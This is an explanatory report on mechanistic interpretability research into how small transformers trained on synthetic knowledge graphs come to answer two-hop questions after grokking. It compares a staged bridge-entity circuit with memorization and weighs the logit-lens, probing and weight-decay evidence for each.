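# How small transformers answer two-hop questions after grokking: the staged circuit and the evidence for it

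## The two-hop task, the model and the delayed generalization

Answering a two-hop question requires combining two facts through an entity that the question doesn't name. For example, "Which city does Ada's teacher live in?" can be answered by knowing that Ada's teacher is Ben and that Ben lives in Oslo. Language models that have learned both facts often fail to combine them when they must answer without writing out the intermediate step. Researchers call this failure the compositionality gap, and answering without written steps implicit reasoning.

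Two-hop reasoning is hard to study in large pretrained models. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can inspect their training data closely enough to tell reasoning from memory, since some web page may have stated the combined fact. One line of research therefore trains small models from scratch on invented facts, so that the experimenter knows every example in the training data. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this work. Its models first memorized the two-hop answers in the training data and only much later began to answer questions that combined facts in ways the training data did not contain.

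Late success of this kind is called grokking. In this report, the term means generalization to unseen examples that arrives long after training accuracy has levelled off near 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described it in *Grokking*, which studied small networks that learned algorithmically generated tables. Accuracy on unseen examples rose from chance to perfect, in some cases well after the network had overfitted its training set.

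### Facts and queries

An atomic fact is a single triple of subject, relation and object. Six of them make a toy graph, with entities as nodes and facts as labelled arrows:

- (Ada, teacher, Ben)
- (Cal, friend, Ben)
- (Ben, city, Oslo)
- (Ben, employer, Acme)
- (Dan, boss, Eve)
- (Eve, city, Rome)

A two-hop query follows two arrows in a row. It supplies a head entity h and two relations, r1 and r2, and asks for the tail entity t at the end of the path. The rule behind it is

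(h, r1, b) and (b, r2, t) together imply (h, r1, r2) → t,

where b is the bridge entity, the node in the middle. In (Ada, teacher, city) the head is Ada, the bridge is Ben and the tail is Oslo. The toy graph allows four more queries: (Ada, teacher, employer), (Cal, friend, city), (Cal, friend, employer) and (Dan, boss, city).

The models in these experiments receive strings of tokens instead of sentences. By default, each entity and each relation has its own token, which is an arbitrary symbol. An atomic fact is therefore three tokens long and a two-hop example is four (h, r1, r2, t). In both, the model must predict the last token from those before it. Because the symbols are arbitrary, they give the model no initial information that cities belong to people or that Ben and Oslo are different kinds of thing.

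### The transformer

A decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, turns each input token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer updates a vector by adding to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* gives the update as a sum, which in the notation of Wang and colleagues reads

S[i, a] = S[i−1, a] + attention output + feed-forward output.

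The hidden state S[i, a] is the vector after layer i at the position of token a. The attention part of a layer brings in information from the vectors at other positions, while the feed-forward part works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model multiplies the vector after the last layer by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction.

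A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In a two-hop query, the position of h can access only h, the position of r1 can access h and r1, and only the position of r2 can access the whole query. The model must therefore produce its answer at r2. In an eight-layer model, the answer comes from S[8, r2].

Because of the mask, the position of r1 never receives anything from r2, so the states there are the same whether the input is the two-hop query (Ada, teacher, city), the query (Ada, teacher, employer), or only the first two tokens of the atomic fact (Ada, teacher, Ben). Training on the atomic fact teaches the model to output Ben at that position. This matters for interpreting the later experiments, because a model that has learned its atomic facts will have Ben available in the final layer at "teacher" even if it gets from Ada to Oslo some other way.

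### The synthetic data

Wang and colleagues generated a random graph with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 facts with randomly chosen objects, which gives 40,000 atomic facts. An entity's 20 facts all use different relations, so every valid query has exactly one right answer.

The training set contains 38,000 in-distribution (ID) facts and 2,000 out-of-distribution (OOD) facts, a 95 to 5 split. The ID facts appear alone and are also used to build two-hop examples, while the OOD facts appear only alone. Both groups share the same entities and relations, and a typical entity is the subject of nineteen ID facts and one OOD fact. The label OOD can mislead, because the model learns these facts too and sees their entities many times in training. They are OOD only in that no two-hop training example uses them.

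In the toy graph, suppose the four facts that involve Ben are ID and the two that involve Eve are OOD. Training might then include (Ada, teacher, city) → Oslo and (Cal, friend, employer) → Acme. The queries (Ada, teacher, employer) and (Cal, friend, city) are left for testing. Each combines two facts that have appeared in two-hop training examples, but not together. The query (Dan, boss, city) is a harder test because neither of its facts has appeared in any two-hop example.

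Each query type has a two-letter name, with one letter per hop, in order. I stands for an ID fact and O for an OOD fact. The counts in the table follow from the size of the graph, which has 40,000 facts with 20 continuations each, making 800,000 possible two-hop queries.

| Type | First hop | Second hop | Toy example | Approximate number in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | ID | ID | (Ada, teacher, employer) | 722,000 |
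| OI | OOD | ID | (Cal, friend, city), if (Cal, friend, Ben) were OOD | 38,000 |
| IO | ID | OOD | (Ada, teacher, employer), if (Ben, employer, Acme) were OOD | 38,000 |
| OO | OOD | OOD | (Dan, boss, city) | 2,000 |

Wang and colleagues tested only II queries, which they called ID generalization, and OO queries, which they called OOD generalization. A model that fails on OO queries might be failing at the first hop, the second, or both. Ye and colleagues added the two mixed types and found that results differed between them.

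The inferred/atomic ratio, φ, is the number of two-hop training examples divided by the number of ID facts. At φ = 7.2, the value for the main accuracy curve, the training set contains 273,600 two-hop examples, or about 38% of all II queries. Every example uses one ID fact as its first hop and one as its second, so φ is also the average number of times an ID fact appears in each position. A fact like (Ben, city, Oslo) would be the second hop in about seven examples, each with a different first-hop fact that ends in Ben.

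### The accuracy curve

The model has 8 layers, vectors of width 768 and 12 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Wang and colleagues trained it with the standard optimizer AdamW, a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 512 examples per step and a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every step, which over a long run favours solutions that work with smaller weights.

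Accuracy on the training data, including both atomic facts and two-hop examples, passed 99% at around 14,000 steps. Until then, accuracy on unseen II queries had never exceeded 9.2%, well above the 0.05% expected from guessing among 2,000 entities but far below what a model that had learned the rule would score. Wang and colleagues kept training past the point where the usual advice is to stop, and II accuracy rose until it was nearly perfect, after roughly 50 times as many steps as the model had needed to fit the training data. With 313,600 training examples, the model took about 23 passes through the data to memorize it and more than a thousand to generalize.

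OO accuracy stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues extended the run to 2 million steps and saw no sign of a rise.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, rebuilt the data at the same φ and trained a model of the same depth and width for 3.5 million steps, with batches of 1,024 on each of four processors. Their model again memorized early and then rose slowly to perfect accuracy on II queries, while OO accuracy remained near chance throughout. With the larger batches, their run made roughly 45,000 passes through the training set, compared with about 3,000 in the 2 million steps of Wang and colleagues. Stopping too soon is therefore unlikely to explain the OO failure. Their test used only 1,987 OO queries, compared with 3,000 of each other type, because a graph of this size contains hardly any more.

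The length of the delay depends heavily on φ. Wang and colleagues tried six values between 3.6 and 18, and II accuracy rose sooner at higher ratios. At φ = 18 it reached 96.7% before training accuracy had levelled off, so the model generalized with hardly any grokking in the strict sense. The number of entities mattered much less. With φ fixed at 9.0, graphs of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 entities produced much the same curves when plotted against passes through the data. Wang and colleagues argued that grokking depends on the composition of the training data rather than on a critical amount of it, which had been the focus of earlier explanations.

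The experiments do not separate the effect of φ from the effect of coverage, the share of all II queries that appear in the training set. Each entity always has 20 outgoing facts, so an ID fact has about 19 ID continuations on average, and coverage is close to φ divided by 19. Coverage therefore always rose with φ. At φ = 18, the training set contains about 95% of the II queries in the graph.

### Larger models and two-token names

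In *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the conference version of the same paper, Wang, Yue and colleagues tested whether the pattern depends on model size. They compared the 8-layer model with a 24-layer model of width 1,024 and a 36-layer model of width 1,280, at three values of φ. The larger models needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved like the 8-layer one, with no success on OO queries. The evidence for that failure is weaker than for the small model, because the published curves for this comparison cover only about the first 30,000 steps.

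The one-token names are another artificial feature, since real names usually span several tokens and share parts with other names. To imitate this, Wang and colleagues gave every entity a first and a last name, drawn from two lists of equal length. With 50 names on each list, 40 entities share each first name and 40 share each last name. The model generalized to II queries in every case, but later when more entities shared a name. OO accuracy again stayed at zero.

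Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, instead shrank the graph to 200 entities and 20 relations, so that every entity has every relation. A model of the same dimensions learned faster on this denser graph, but with the original kind of training data, its OO accuracy also stayed near zero.

### What accuracy leaves open

Late success on II queries cannot come from recalling stored answers, because those queries were never in the training data. Several explanations remain for how a model answers (Ada, teacher, employer) with Acme. It may find Ben first and then look up Ben's employer. But in a graph with many more facts about Ben, it could also have learned that "Ada, teacher" and "Cal, friend" lead to the same answer whenever the second relation is the same. It could then carry Acme over from the memorized example (Cal, friend, employer) without using the fact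 (Ben, employer, Acme). Both procedures could produce the same rising curve.

Wang and colleagues concluded from the model's hidden states that its lower layers find the bridge entity and its upper layers then apply the second relation to it. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which studies transformers that reuse the same weights across layers, reports that a model can grok without such a circuit and can acquire the circuit without grokking, so the delay in generalization is not evidence for the circuit. Identifying the computation that produces the late correct answers requires experiments on the hidden states.

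## What the staged circuit and the memorizing solution each compute

A model can get from (Ada, teacher, city) to Oslo by finding Ada's teacher, Ben, and then looking up Ben's city. It can also store Oslo as the answer to that exact combination of tokens. Wang and colleagues concluded that their model starts with stored answers and switches to the two lookups during grokking. Their explanation is that the two lookups need far fewer stored items, and weight decay favours solutions that store less.

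### The staged circuit

The staged circuit is a claim about six hidden states. Wang and colleagues began with nine, one for each of the three input positions at layers 0, 5 and 8, where layer 0 means the token's vector before the first layer. They dropped two because final-layer states at earlier positions feed into nothing further, and a third because causal tracing found it unimportant. On the query (Ada, teacher, city), the remaining states work as follows:

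1. The three positions start with vectors for Ada, "teacher" and "city".
2. In layers 1 to 5, attention at the position of "teacher" brings in information about Ada, and the model retrieves the fact (Ada, teacher, Ben). S[5, r1] now holds Ben.
3. Over the same five layers, nothing about Ada or "teacher" enters the position of "city", so S[5, r2] still holds "city".
4. In layers 6 to 8, attention at the position of "city" brings in Ben from the position of "teacher", and the model retrieves (Ben, city, Oslo). S[8, r2] now holds Oslo, and the output matrix gives Oslo the highest score.

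The circuit must include attention steps because only attention moves information between positions in a transformer. Wang and colleagues described the circuit in terms of whole hidden states, so their description does not identify which attention heads and feed-forward weights carry out each lookup.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, describe this kind of computation as the composition of two functions. In the letters used here, it is

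t = f2(f1(h, r1), r2),

with f1(Ada, teacher) = Ben and f2(Ben, city) = Oslo. The query (Cal, friend, city) goes through a different entry of f1, which also gives Ben, and then through the same entry of f2. One stored fact about Ben therefore serves every pair that leads to Ben, and in the graph of Wang and colleagues about 19 ID facts end in a typical entity. This sharing is what lets the circuit answer queries it has never seen. For (Ada, teacher, employer), it can learn the entry f1(Ada, teacher) from the training example about Ben's city and the entry f2(Ben, employer) from the example (Cal, friend, employer).

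### Why the second lookup needs its own copy of the facts

The model has already stored (Ben, city, Oslo) as an atomic fact. When the input is "Ben, city", Ben enters at layer 0, and the lower layers retrieve Oslo at the position of "city". In the two-hop query, Ben first appears around layer 5, as an internal state rather than an input token, after the layers that hold the fact about his city have already run. The computation passes through each layer once, so S[5, r1] cannot return to layer 1. Because each layer has its own weights, layers 6 to 8 can produce Oslo only if their weights also contain the fact.

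A more compact design would use a single function twice, f(f(h, r1), r2). Johnston and colleagues argued that this requires recurrence, in which the model feeds a result back through the same weights. A transformer that ran the same block of layers twice could do it. They suggested that in an ordinary transformer, f1 and f2 may have to store the same facts in different places, but noted that the architecture permits many other algorithms.

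Training on atomic facts alone does not create upper copies of them. Zhang and colleagues explained that on the input "Ben, city", the lower layers have already produced a representation of Oslo, so the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. They never have to apply "city" to an internal representation of Ben. Only two-hop training examples require that step. The staged circuit should therefore have upper copies only of facts that appear as the second hop of some training example. In the toy graph, (Eve, city, Rome) would have a lower copy but no upper one, so the model would fail on (Dan, boss, city) even if the lower layers found Eve. Experiments with held-out facts and retraining test this prediction directly.

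### The memorizing solution

The memorizing solution computes one function of all three tokens, m(h, r1, r2) = t. Attention brings information about Ada and "teacher" to the position of "city", where the weights map the whole combination to Oslo. This computation doesn't use Ben, even though training on the atomic facts makes him available at "teacher". The model must therefore store (Cal, friend, city) → Oslo as a separate entry, although both answers depend on the same fact about Ben. It has no entry for the query (Ada, teacher, employer), so it can answer correctly only by chance.

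Wang and colleagues inferred this solution because the early model seemed to lack a second hop starting from Ben. They said only that the model was very likely memorizing most of its two-hop examples before grokking. Their accuracy curve supports this caution, because the early model scored clearly above chance on unseen II queries. A table of unrelated entries would have scored near chance, so the model probably had some shared structure.

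### Counting stored items

Wang and colleagues compared the two solutions by the number of facts each must store. At φ = 9, the training set contains 9 × 38,000 = 342,000 two-hop examples. The memorizing solution stores each of these separately along with the 40,000 atomic facts, for a total of 382,000 items. The staged circuit stores the 40,000 atomic facts in its lower layers and a second copy of at most 38,000 ID facts in its upper layers, for a total of at most 78,000 items, or about a fifth as many.

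At φ = 3.6, the smallest ratio that Wang and colleagues tried, there are 136,800 two-hop examples. Memorizing takes 176,800 items, about 2.3 times the staged circuit's maximum of 78,000. At this ratio, about 1,000 ID facts would by chance never appear as a second hop, so the staged circuit's real total would be nearer 77,000. At φ = 9 this correction is negligible. In general, the memorizing total is 40,000 + 38,000φ, which keeps growing with φ, while the staged total never exceeds 78,000.

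The count also fits the finding that graph size hardly matters when φ is fixed. With 10,000 entities and φ = 9, memorizing takes 1.91 million items and the staged circuit takes at most 390,000. Both totals are five times those for 2,000 entities, so their ratio is the same.

The number of different facts that appear as second hops can never exceed the number of two-hop examples, so by this count the staged circuit never stores more than the memorizing solution, though its advantage shrinks as φ falls. If memorizing does become more efficient below some value of φ, the reason must be overhead that the count leaves out, such as the weights that carry Ben from one position to another. Wang and colleagues regarded that overhead as minor once the number of facts is large.

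Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on templated questions about 1,000 to 250,000 fictional people. Each person had 17 relations to other people and 4 further properties, such as a birth city. They used the models' errors to calculate how many bits of information a model must contain if it stores each fact once, stores each fact twice, or stores every two-hop answer separately. They compared the results with an earlier estimate that trained transformers hold up to about 2 bits per parameter. The assumption that each fact is stored twice fitted that estimate best. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, the results moved closer to those expected if each fact is stored once, which makes sense if written steps let a model reuse the same lookup.

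This result supports the assumption behind the staged circuit's total, but Johnston and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the method, which tests the 2-bit limit and the proposed algorithm together. Their models reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter on one-hop questions, so the 2-bit limit is itself uncertain.

A shortage of space cannot explain the change in Wang and colleagues' model. Picking one answer out of 2,000 entities takes about 11 bits, so the 382,000 items of the memorizing solution at φ = 9 take about 4.2 million bits. The model's eight layers contain roughly 57 million weights, which at 2 bits each could hold about 113 million bits, or about 27 times what the memorized answers need. The model has room for both solutions, so something else in training must favor the smaller one.

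### Why weight decay should favour the cheaper solution

Wang and colleagues took their explanation from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Efficiency here means the size of the output scores that a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Training with weight decay minimizes

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × norm²,

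where α sets the strength of the decay.

A model that already answers every training example correctly can still reduce its prediction loss by raising the score of the right answer, because the loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. Higher scores require larger weights, but weight decay shrinks the weights, so training settles where the two effects balance. Suppose two circuits both contribute to the right answer's score, and the first needs a weight norm of 2 to make the contribution that the second makes with a norm of 1. Since the penalty is proportional to the square of the norm, it is four times as large for the first circuit. Gradient descent can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the second circuit and weakening the first. Training accuracy stays at 100% throughout, but accuracy on unseen queries rises if the second circuit is also the one that generalizes.

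For this process to look like grokking, the generalizing circuit must also develop more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simple simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two hand-built lookup tables, one generalizing and one memorizing. When the generalizing table was more efficient but slower to develop, test performance improved after a delay. When it was less efficient than the memorizing table, test performance never improved. When both tables developed at the same speed, test performance improved without a delay.

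Varma and colleagues then tested the theory on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to find. These networks needed a larger norm to reach the same scores as the training set grew, while networks that had learned the rule for addition did not. The theory also implies that a network should lose its ability to generalize if training continues on a sufficiently small subset of the data, because memorizing a few examples takes only a small norm. They observed this loss and called it ungrokking.

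Wang and colleagues applied the argument to two-hop queries, using φ in place of training set size. As φ rises, memorizing becomes less efficient while the staged circuit's efficiency hardly changes, so the change to the staged circuit should come sooner. Their accuracy curves show that pattern. They also varied the weight decay at φ = 9, with 2,000 entities. II accuracy rose sooner with stronger decay and later with weaker decay, as the argument predicts.

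### Limits of the efficiency argument

Wang and colleagues used the number of stored facts as a proxy for complexity and did not measure the parameter norm of either circuit. The count tracks the norm only if every stored item adds about the same amount to it, and there are reasons to doubt that. The upper layers have to look up a fact from an internal representation of Ben, while the lower layers look one up from his token. Memorized answers might also share weights, which would give them a smaller norm than a list of separate entries. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the memorizing algorithm even in their much simpler addition task.

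The weight-decay test also provides little evidence about which circuit emerges, though it supports a general account of grokking. Stronger decay should speed up the change from memorization to any generalizing solution with a smaller norm, whether or not that solution goes through Ben.

Weight decay is not the whole cause of grokking. Varma and colleagues pointed out that grokking sometimes occurs without it, though more slowly, and suggested that gradient descent may have a similar tendency. They did not explain why generalizing circuits take longer to develop.

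Training may also never reach a solution that needs less storage, even when one exists. Johnston and colleagues saw this when they gave each fictional person 4 relations instead of 17, while two-hop questions still outnumbered one-hop questions ten to one. Some of their small models memorized the two-hop answers one by one, barely learned the one-hop facts and failed on every kind of held-out question. They suspected that the memorized answers had filled the models' capacity. Learning the one-hop facts would then have meant losing correct two-hop answers, although a model that combined facts would have done better overall. The much larger model of Wang and colleagues would not face this obstacle.

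The argument assumes that both solutions exist and compares their efficiency. It can explain why a model that contained both would shift from one to the other. Finding out whether the trained model contains either one requires measuring its hidden states.

### A third candidate: a code for the pair

For those measurements, it helps to have an alternative to the staged circuit that gives the same answers. Suppose S[5, r1] holds a code for the pair (Ada, teacher) instead of a representation of Ben, and the upper layers combine that code with "city" to give Oslo. This alternative is hypothetical and was added for the analysis, not proposed by Wang and colleagues.

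If every pair had an unrelated code, the upper layers would need a separate entry for each combination of a pair and a second relation. The model would still be memorizing, but in two stages. It would need the same 342,000 entries at φ = 9 and could not answer unseen queries. To generalize, the model would have to treat the codes for (Ada, teacher) and (Cal, friend) alike, which it could learn from the answers they share.

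Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied this kind of learning in transformers of the same depth and width. They trained only on two-hop examples, which did not name the bridge entity. The models learned to answer unseen queries sooner when the training data contained more cases in which two pairs with the same bridge appeared with the same final input. Internal states for such pairs formed clusters, which did not necessarily align with the model's output vocabulary. Once the clusters are tight, every pair that leads to Ben produces nearly the same state, so there is little difference between a code for the pair and a representation of Ben.

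Clusters do not always merge that far. Chang and colleagues also built a task in which the middle token affects the answer both through the bridge and separately. After 36,000 passes through the data, a model reached 96% accuracy on unseen combinations, yet its states were still grouped by the bridge and the middle token together. A model can therefore reach high accuracy even when its states distinguish more than the bridge entity. This result does not carry over directly to ordinary two-hop queries, where "teacher" affects the answer only by leading to Ben.

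Shared contexts may also explain the effect of φ. In Wang and colleagues' data, two ID pairs with the same bridge share on average about φ²/19 second relations in training, which is about 0.7 at φ = 3.6, 4.3 at φ = 9 and 17 at φ = 18. Faster generalization at higher φ could therefore reflect stronger evidence that two pairs are interchangeable, greater storage savings, or both.

The table lists each candidate's predictions for four measurements. Decoding Ben at "teacher" does little to distinguish the candidates, because training on the atomic facts encourages every model to represent him there. Failing to decode him would not refute the staged circuit either, since the upper layers could use a representation of Ben that does not resemble his output token. Disturbing S[5, r1] can show that the answer depends on that state, but not whether the state represents Ben or the pair. All three candidates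 should fail on facts that training never used as a second hop, so failure there mainly counts against a model that reuses one copy of its facts. The best test for distinguishing the staged circuit from the pair code is a transplant in which training never combined the source pair with the target's second relation.

| Measurement | Staged circuit | Memorizing solution | Pair code (hypothetical) |
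|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding b from S[5, r1] | Succeeds if the model represents b in a form close to its output vocabulary | May succeed because of the atomic facts, though the answer does not depend on b | May succeed because of the atomic facts, though the upper layers use the pair's code |
| Disturbing S[5, r1] | The answer changes | Little effect if information about h and r1 has already reached r2 in the lower layers | The answer changes |
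| Transplanting S[5, r1] from another query | The new answer follows from the moved bridge entity, whichever pair it came from | The new answer does not follow from the moved bridge entity | The new answer follows if training combined the source pair with the target's r2, or if pairs with the same bridge have similar codes |
| Testing facts never trained as a second hop | Fails, because the upper layers have no copy of the fact | Fails, because the query has no stored answer | Fails, because the upper layers never learned to combine any code for b with that relation |

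## Logit-lens evidence: which entities can be read from the hidden states

If the staged circuit account is right, then for the query (Ada, teacher, city), the hidden state S[5, r1] should encode Ben and S[5, r2] should encode "city". A hidden state is a list of 768 numbers, so testing this requires a way to turn those numbers into tokens. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a state from an earlier layer.

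### How the logit lens works

The logit lens takes a vector from any layer, skips the layers that remain, and applies the final normalization and the output matrix. Zhang and colleagues write this as a formula. In the notation used here, the lens gives token x the probability

p(x | S[i, a]) = the entry for x in softmax(Eᵀ LayerNorm(S[i, a])).

LayerNorm, the model's final normalization step, rescales the hidden state. E holds one vector for each token, and a token scores higher when the rescaled hidden state points more closely along that token's vector. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results add up to 1. If the vocabulary contained only Ben, Oslo and "city", with scores of 3, 1 and −2, their probabilities would be about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006.

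At layer 8, the lens gives the model's actual prediction. At layer 5, it gives the prediction the model would make if layers 6 to 8 added nothing. This earlier prediction can be informative because each layer adds to the hidden state, so whatever the lower layers add in the direction of Ben's output vector stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

The lens can also miss information, since Ben would rank low if the state represented him in a direction unlike his output vector.

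To summarize the lens over many queries, Wang and colleagues used the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). They ranked all tokens by score on each query, took 1 divided by the rank of the token of interest, and averaged the results:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N).

Suppose Ben ranks first on one query, second on another and tenth on a third. The MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. If he fell from tenth to thousandth on the third query, the MRR would drop only to 0.50, so the measure mostly reflects how often a token is at or near the top. An MRR of 0.5 could mean the token always ranks second, or ranks first half the time and far down otherwise. A token ranked at random among the 2,200 entities and relations would have an MRR of about 0.004.

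### What changes during grokking

Wang and colleagues applied the lens to 300 two-hop training examples at φ = 9, using checkpoints from the point where training accuracy levelled off until the end of grokking. The bridge entity b ranked high at S[5, r1] throughout. The second relation r2 did not rank high at S[5, r2] at first, but its MRR rose markedly as the model generalized.

The lens should recover r2, here "city", easily at layer 0, because r2 is part of the input and, in models of the GPT-2 type, the matrix E normally also supplies the vectors with which tokens enter the network. At layer 5, "city" is harder to recover before grokking than after. This may be because, in the memorizing solution, the lower layers already combine "city" with Ada and "teacher" to work towards Oslo, which would alter the vector by layer 5. After grokking, the lower layers leave "city" largely as it was,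 which is what Wang and colleagues meant by saying that these layers delay the processing of r2.

Of the two results, only the r2 result follows the change in accuracy. It is consistent with a model that does its second lookup only in the upper layers, but it doesn't show what those layers combine with "city". They could use Ben or a code for the pair (Ada, teacher).

Wang and colleagues also checked the states for OOD facts and found b and r2 in the same places as for ID facts. For the toy query (Dan, boss, city), Eve can be read at "boss" and "city" at its own position, yet the model does not answer Rome. Having both parts available at layer 5 is therefore not enough for a correct answer. Wang and colleagues attributed the failure to the missing upper copy of (Eve, city, Rome). The lens result is compatible with that explanation, but a memorizing model could also produce it, since such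 a model learns the atomic fact (Dan, boss, Eve) too.

### Names of two tokens

The experiment with two-token names is a more demanding test. When Ben has a first and a last name, the atomic fact about Ada's teacher requires the model to output only his first name at "teacher". It outputs his last name one position later, after receiving the first name as input. In a two-hop query, neither name appears in the input, so the state at "teacher" must identify Ben fully for the upper layers to look up facts about him. His first name alone would not be enough, because he shares it with 39 other entities.

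The logit lens is poorly suited to finding the last name at "teacher" because the next output there is the first name. Wang and colleagues instead trained a linear probe, a separate linear classifier, to predict the second token of b from S[5, r1]. They used models trained at φ = 12.6 in which about 13 or 40 entities shared each name. The probe became more accurate throughout grokking and predicted the second token perfectly by the end. Wang and colleagues suggested that storing this extra token might be one reason models with shared names generalize later.

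This result is stronger than the one for single-token names because the readable information grows with II accuracy. Atomic training may still contribute. When the model outputs Ben's last name, the position of his first name can attend back to "teacher", so storing the last name there early could also help with the atomic fact. Wang and colleagues noted that other studies had found tokens beyond the next one in the hidden states of language models. A successful probe also shows only that a linear classifier can extract the information, and the upper layers may not use it.

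### The order in which entities appear

Zhang and colleagues tracked the probabilities of b, r2 and t through all eight layers. In their final model, b had a high probability at position r1 by layer 5. At position r2, the probability of r2 began to fall after layer 5 and the probability of t began to rise. They placed the boundary between the two hops at layer 5, where Wang and colleagues had also divided the circuit.

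The rise in t's probability is informative because it starts only after b has become readable at r1. Some rise is expected, since any model that answers correctly must give t the highest score by layer 8. The fall in r2's probability is not a separate finding, because the probabilities of all tokens at any one state add up to 1. If r2 has most of the probability, t can gain much only if r2 loses some.

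At an earlier checkpoint, after 3,000 steps (about 39 passes through the training data), t already had a significant probability while b was not yet clearly formed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model was recalling memorized answers without relying on the bridge entity. By 100,000 steps (about 1,300 passes), the model had begun to generalize to II queries and its profile matched that of the final model, with the change at position r2 beginning in layer 6. The answer therefore starts to appear in later layers at roughly the stage where generalization begins. This is evidence against the explanation that the model still recalls most answers in its lower layers. It does not distinguish the staged circuit from the pair code, since a model that combines a code for (Ada, teacher) with "city" in the upper layers would produce Oslo equally late.

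Large pretrained models do not always show this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B on questions about real facts that take two to four hops. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt so that the model's output describes it in words. They call it layer-order inversion when the final answer becomes readable in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. Two-hop questions showed no inversion on average. In Llama 3-8B, the bridge entity first became readable at the subject of the question around layer 4.6, and the answer at the last token around layer 10.1. But in the 258 two-hop cases where both entities were readable, the answer came first 37% of the time, and with four hops the share was 70%. These findings limit how far the staged circuit extends to pretrained models, but they do not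 contradict the results from small ones. Nobody controlled which facts were in the training data for GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B, and the models may have learned some of the combined facts directly. Among the small models, the nearest parallel is the 3,000-step checkpoint, where an early answer coincided with memorization.

### The shared prefix

The most direct lens result, that Ben can be read from S[5, r1], is weak evidence for the staged circuit. Because of the causal mask, that state is the same for the two-hop query as for the atomic query (Ada, teacher). Atomic training could therefore make Ben readable there even if the model doesn't use that information to answer the two-hop query.

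Atomic training doesn't fully explain why Ben is readable at layer 5. It requires him only at layer 8, so a model could look up the fact in layers 6 to 8, too late for a second lookup. His being readable by layer 5 is at least consistent with the staged circuit's timing. The important question is whether he becomes readable there only when the model starts to generalize.

Ye and colleagues measured this in an 8-layer model at φ = 7.2. They compared three phases of training: memorization, generalization to II queries, and a later phase in which the model also answers OI queries, whose first hop is an OOD fact. In each phase, they tried to decode b from S[5, r1] in two ways. The direct method was the logit lens. For the full-run method, they moved the state into a random query at the same position, let the remaining layers process it, and decoded the result. The table gives the success rate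 (%) separately for bridge entities reached through ID and OOD facts.

| Method | First-hop fact | Memorization | II generalization | OI generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | ID | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Direct | OOD | 67.7 | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| Full run | ID | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Full run | OOD | 83.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

For ID facts, direct decoding already succeeded 92.1% of the time during memorization, when the model could answer hardly any unseen II queries. The later increase of 6.7 percentage points is much too small to explain how the model went from almost complete failure to success on them. Ye and colleagues concluded that being able to decode b does not explain when reasoning emerges, and their results for ID facts support that conclusion.

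Comparing ID and OOD facts suggests that atomic training is not the only influence on how readable b is. Atomic training treats both kinds of fact the same way, so if it were all that mattered, b should be about equally readable for both. Yet during memorization, the success rate of direct decoding was 24.4 points higher for ID facts. The difference most likely comes from the two-hop training examples, which use only ID facts and seem to make b easier to read at layer 5 even before the model generalizes. This would fit the shared structure already suggested by the early accuracy on unseen II queries, but it does not establish that the upper layers use b.

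Ye and colleagues also claimed that decoding success did not differ significantly between ID and OOD facts during the second phase, when the model answered II queries but failed on OI queries. Their table supports this for the full-run method, with rates of 99.9% for ID facts and 98.6% for OOD facts, but not for direct decoding, with rates of 98.8% and 81.3%. The gap in direct decoding closed in the third phase, as the model learned to answer OI queries. For OOD facts, then, direct readability improved along with generalization, contrary to the general conclusion that the two are unrelated.

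A narrower version of their argument still holds. In the second phase, the lens recovered b for four out of five OOD facts, and the remaining layers could convert nearly all of the states into b, but the model still failed on OI queries. The second hop in those queries is an ID fact, which the model had already learned to use in II queries. So even when the model can produce the bridge entity's name from a state, its second lookup may not be able to use that state.

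### Training without some or all of the atomic facts

Removing atomic facts from training is one way to reduce the effect of the shared prefix. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues removed all the ID atomic facts but kept the two-hop examples built from them. They also kept the OOD atomic facts, whose objects come from the same set of entities, so the model still practiced naming an entity at position r1. They then gave the model the first two tokens of the missing ID facts and checked whether it answered with the right object.

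The model answered some of these queries correctly at first, but its accuracy on them then declined while its accuracy on unseen II queries kept rising. Ye and colleagues interpreted this as a preference for representations that support two-hop answers without being decodable. For example, the model could answer (Ada, teacher, employer) while losing the ability to name Ada's teacher.

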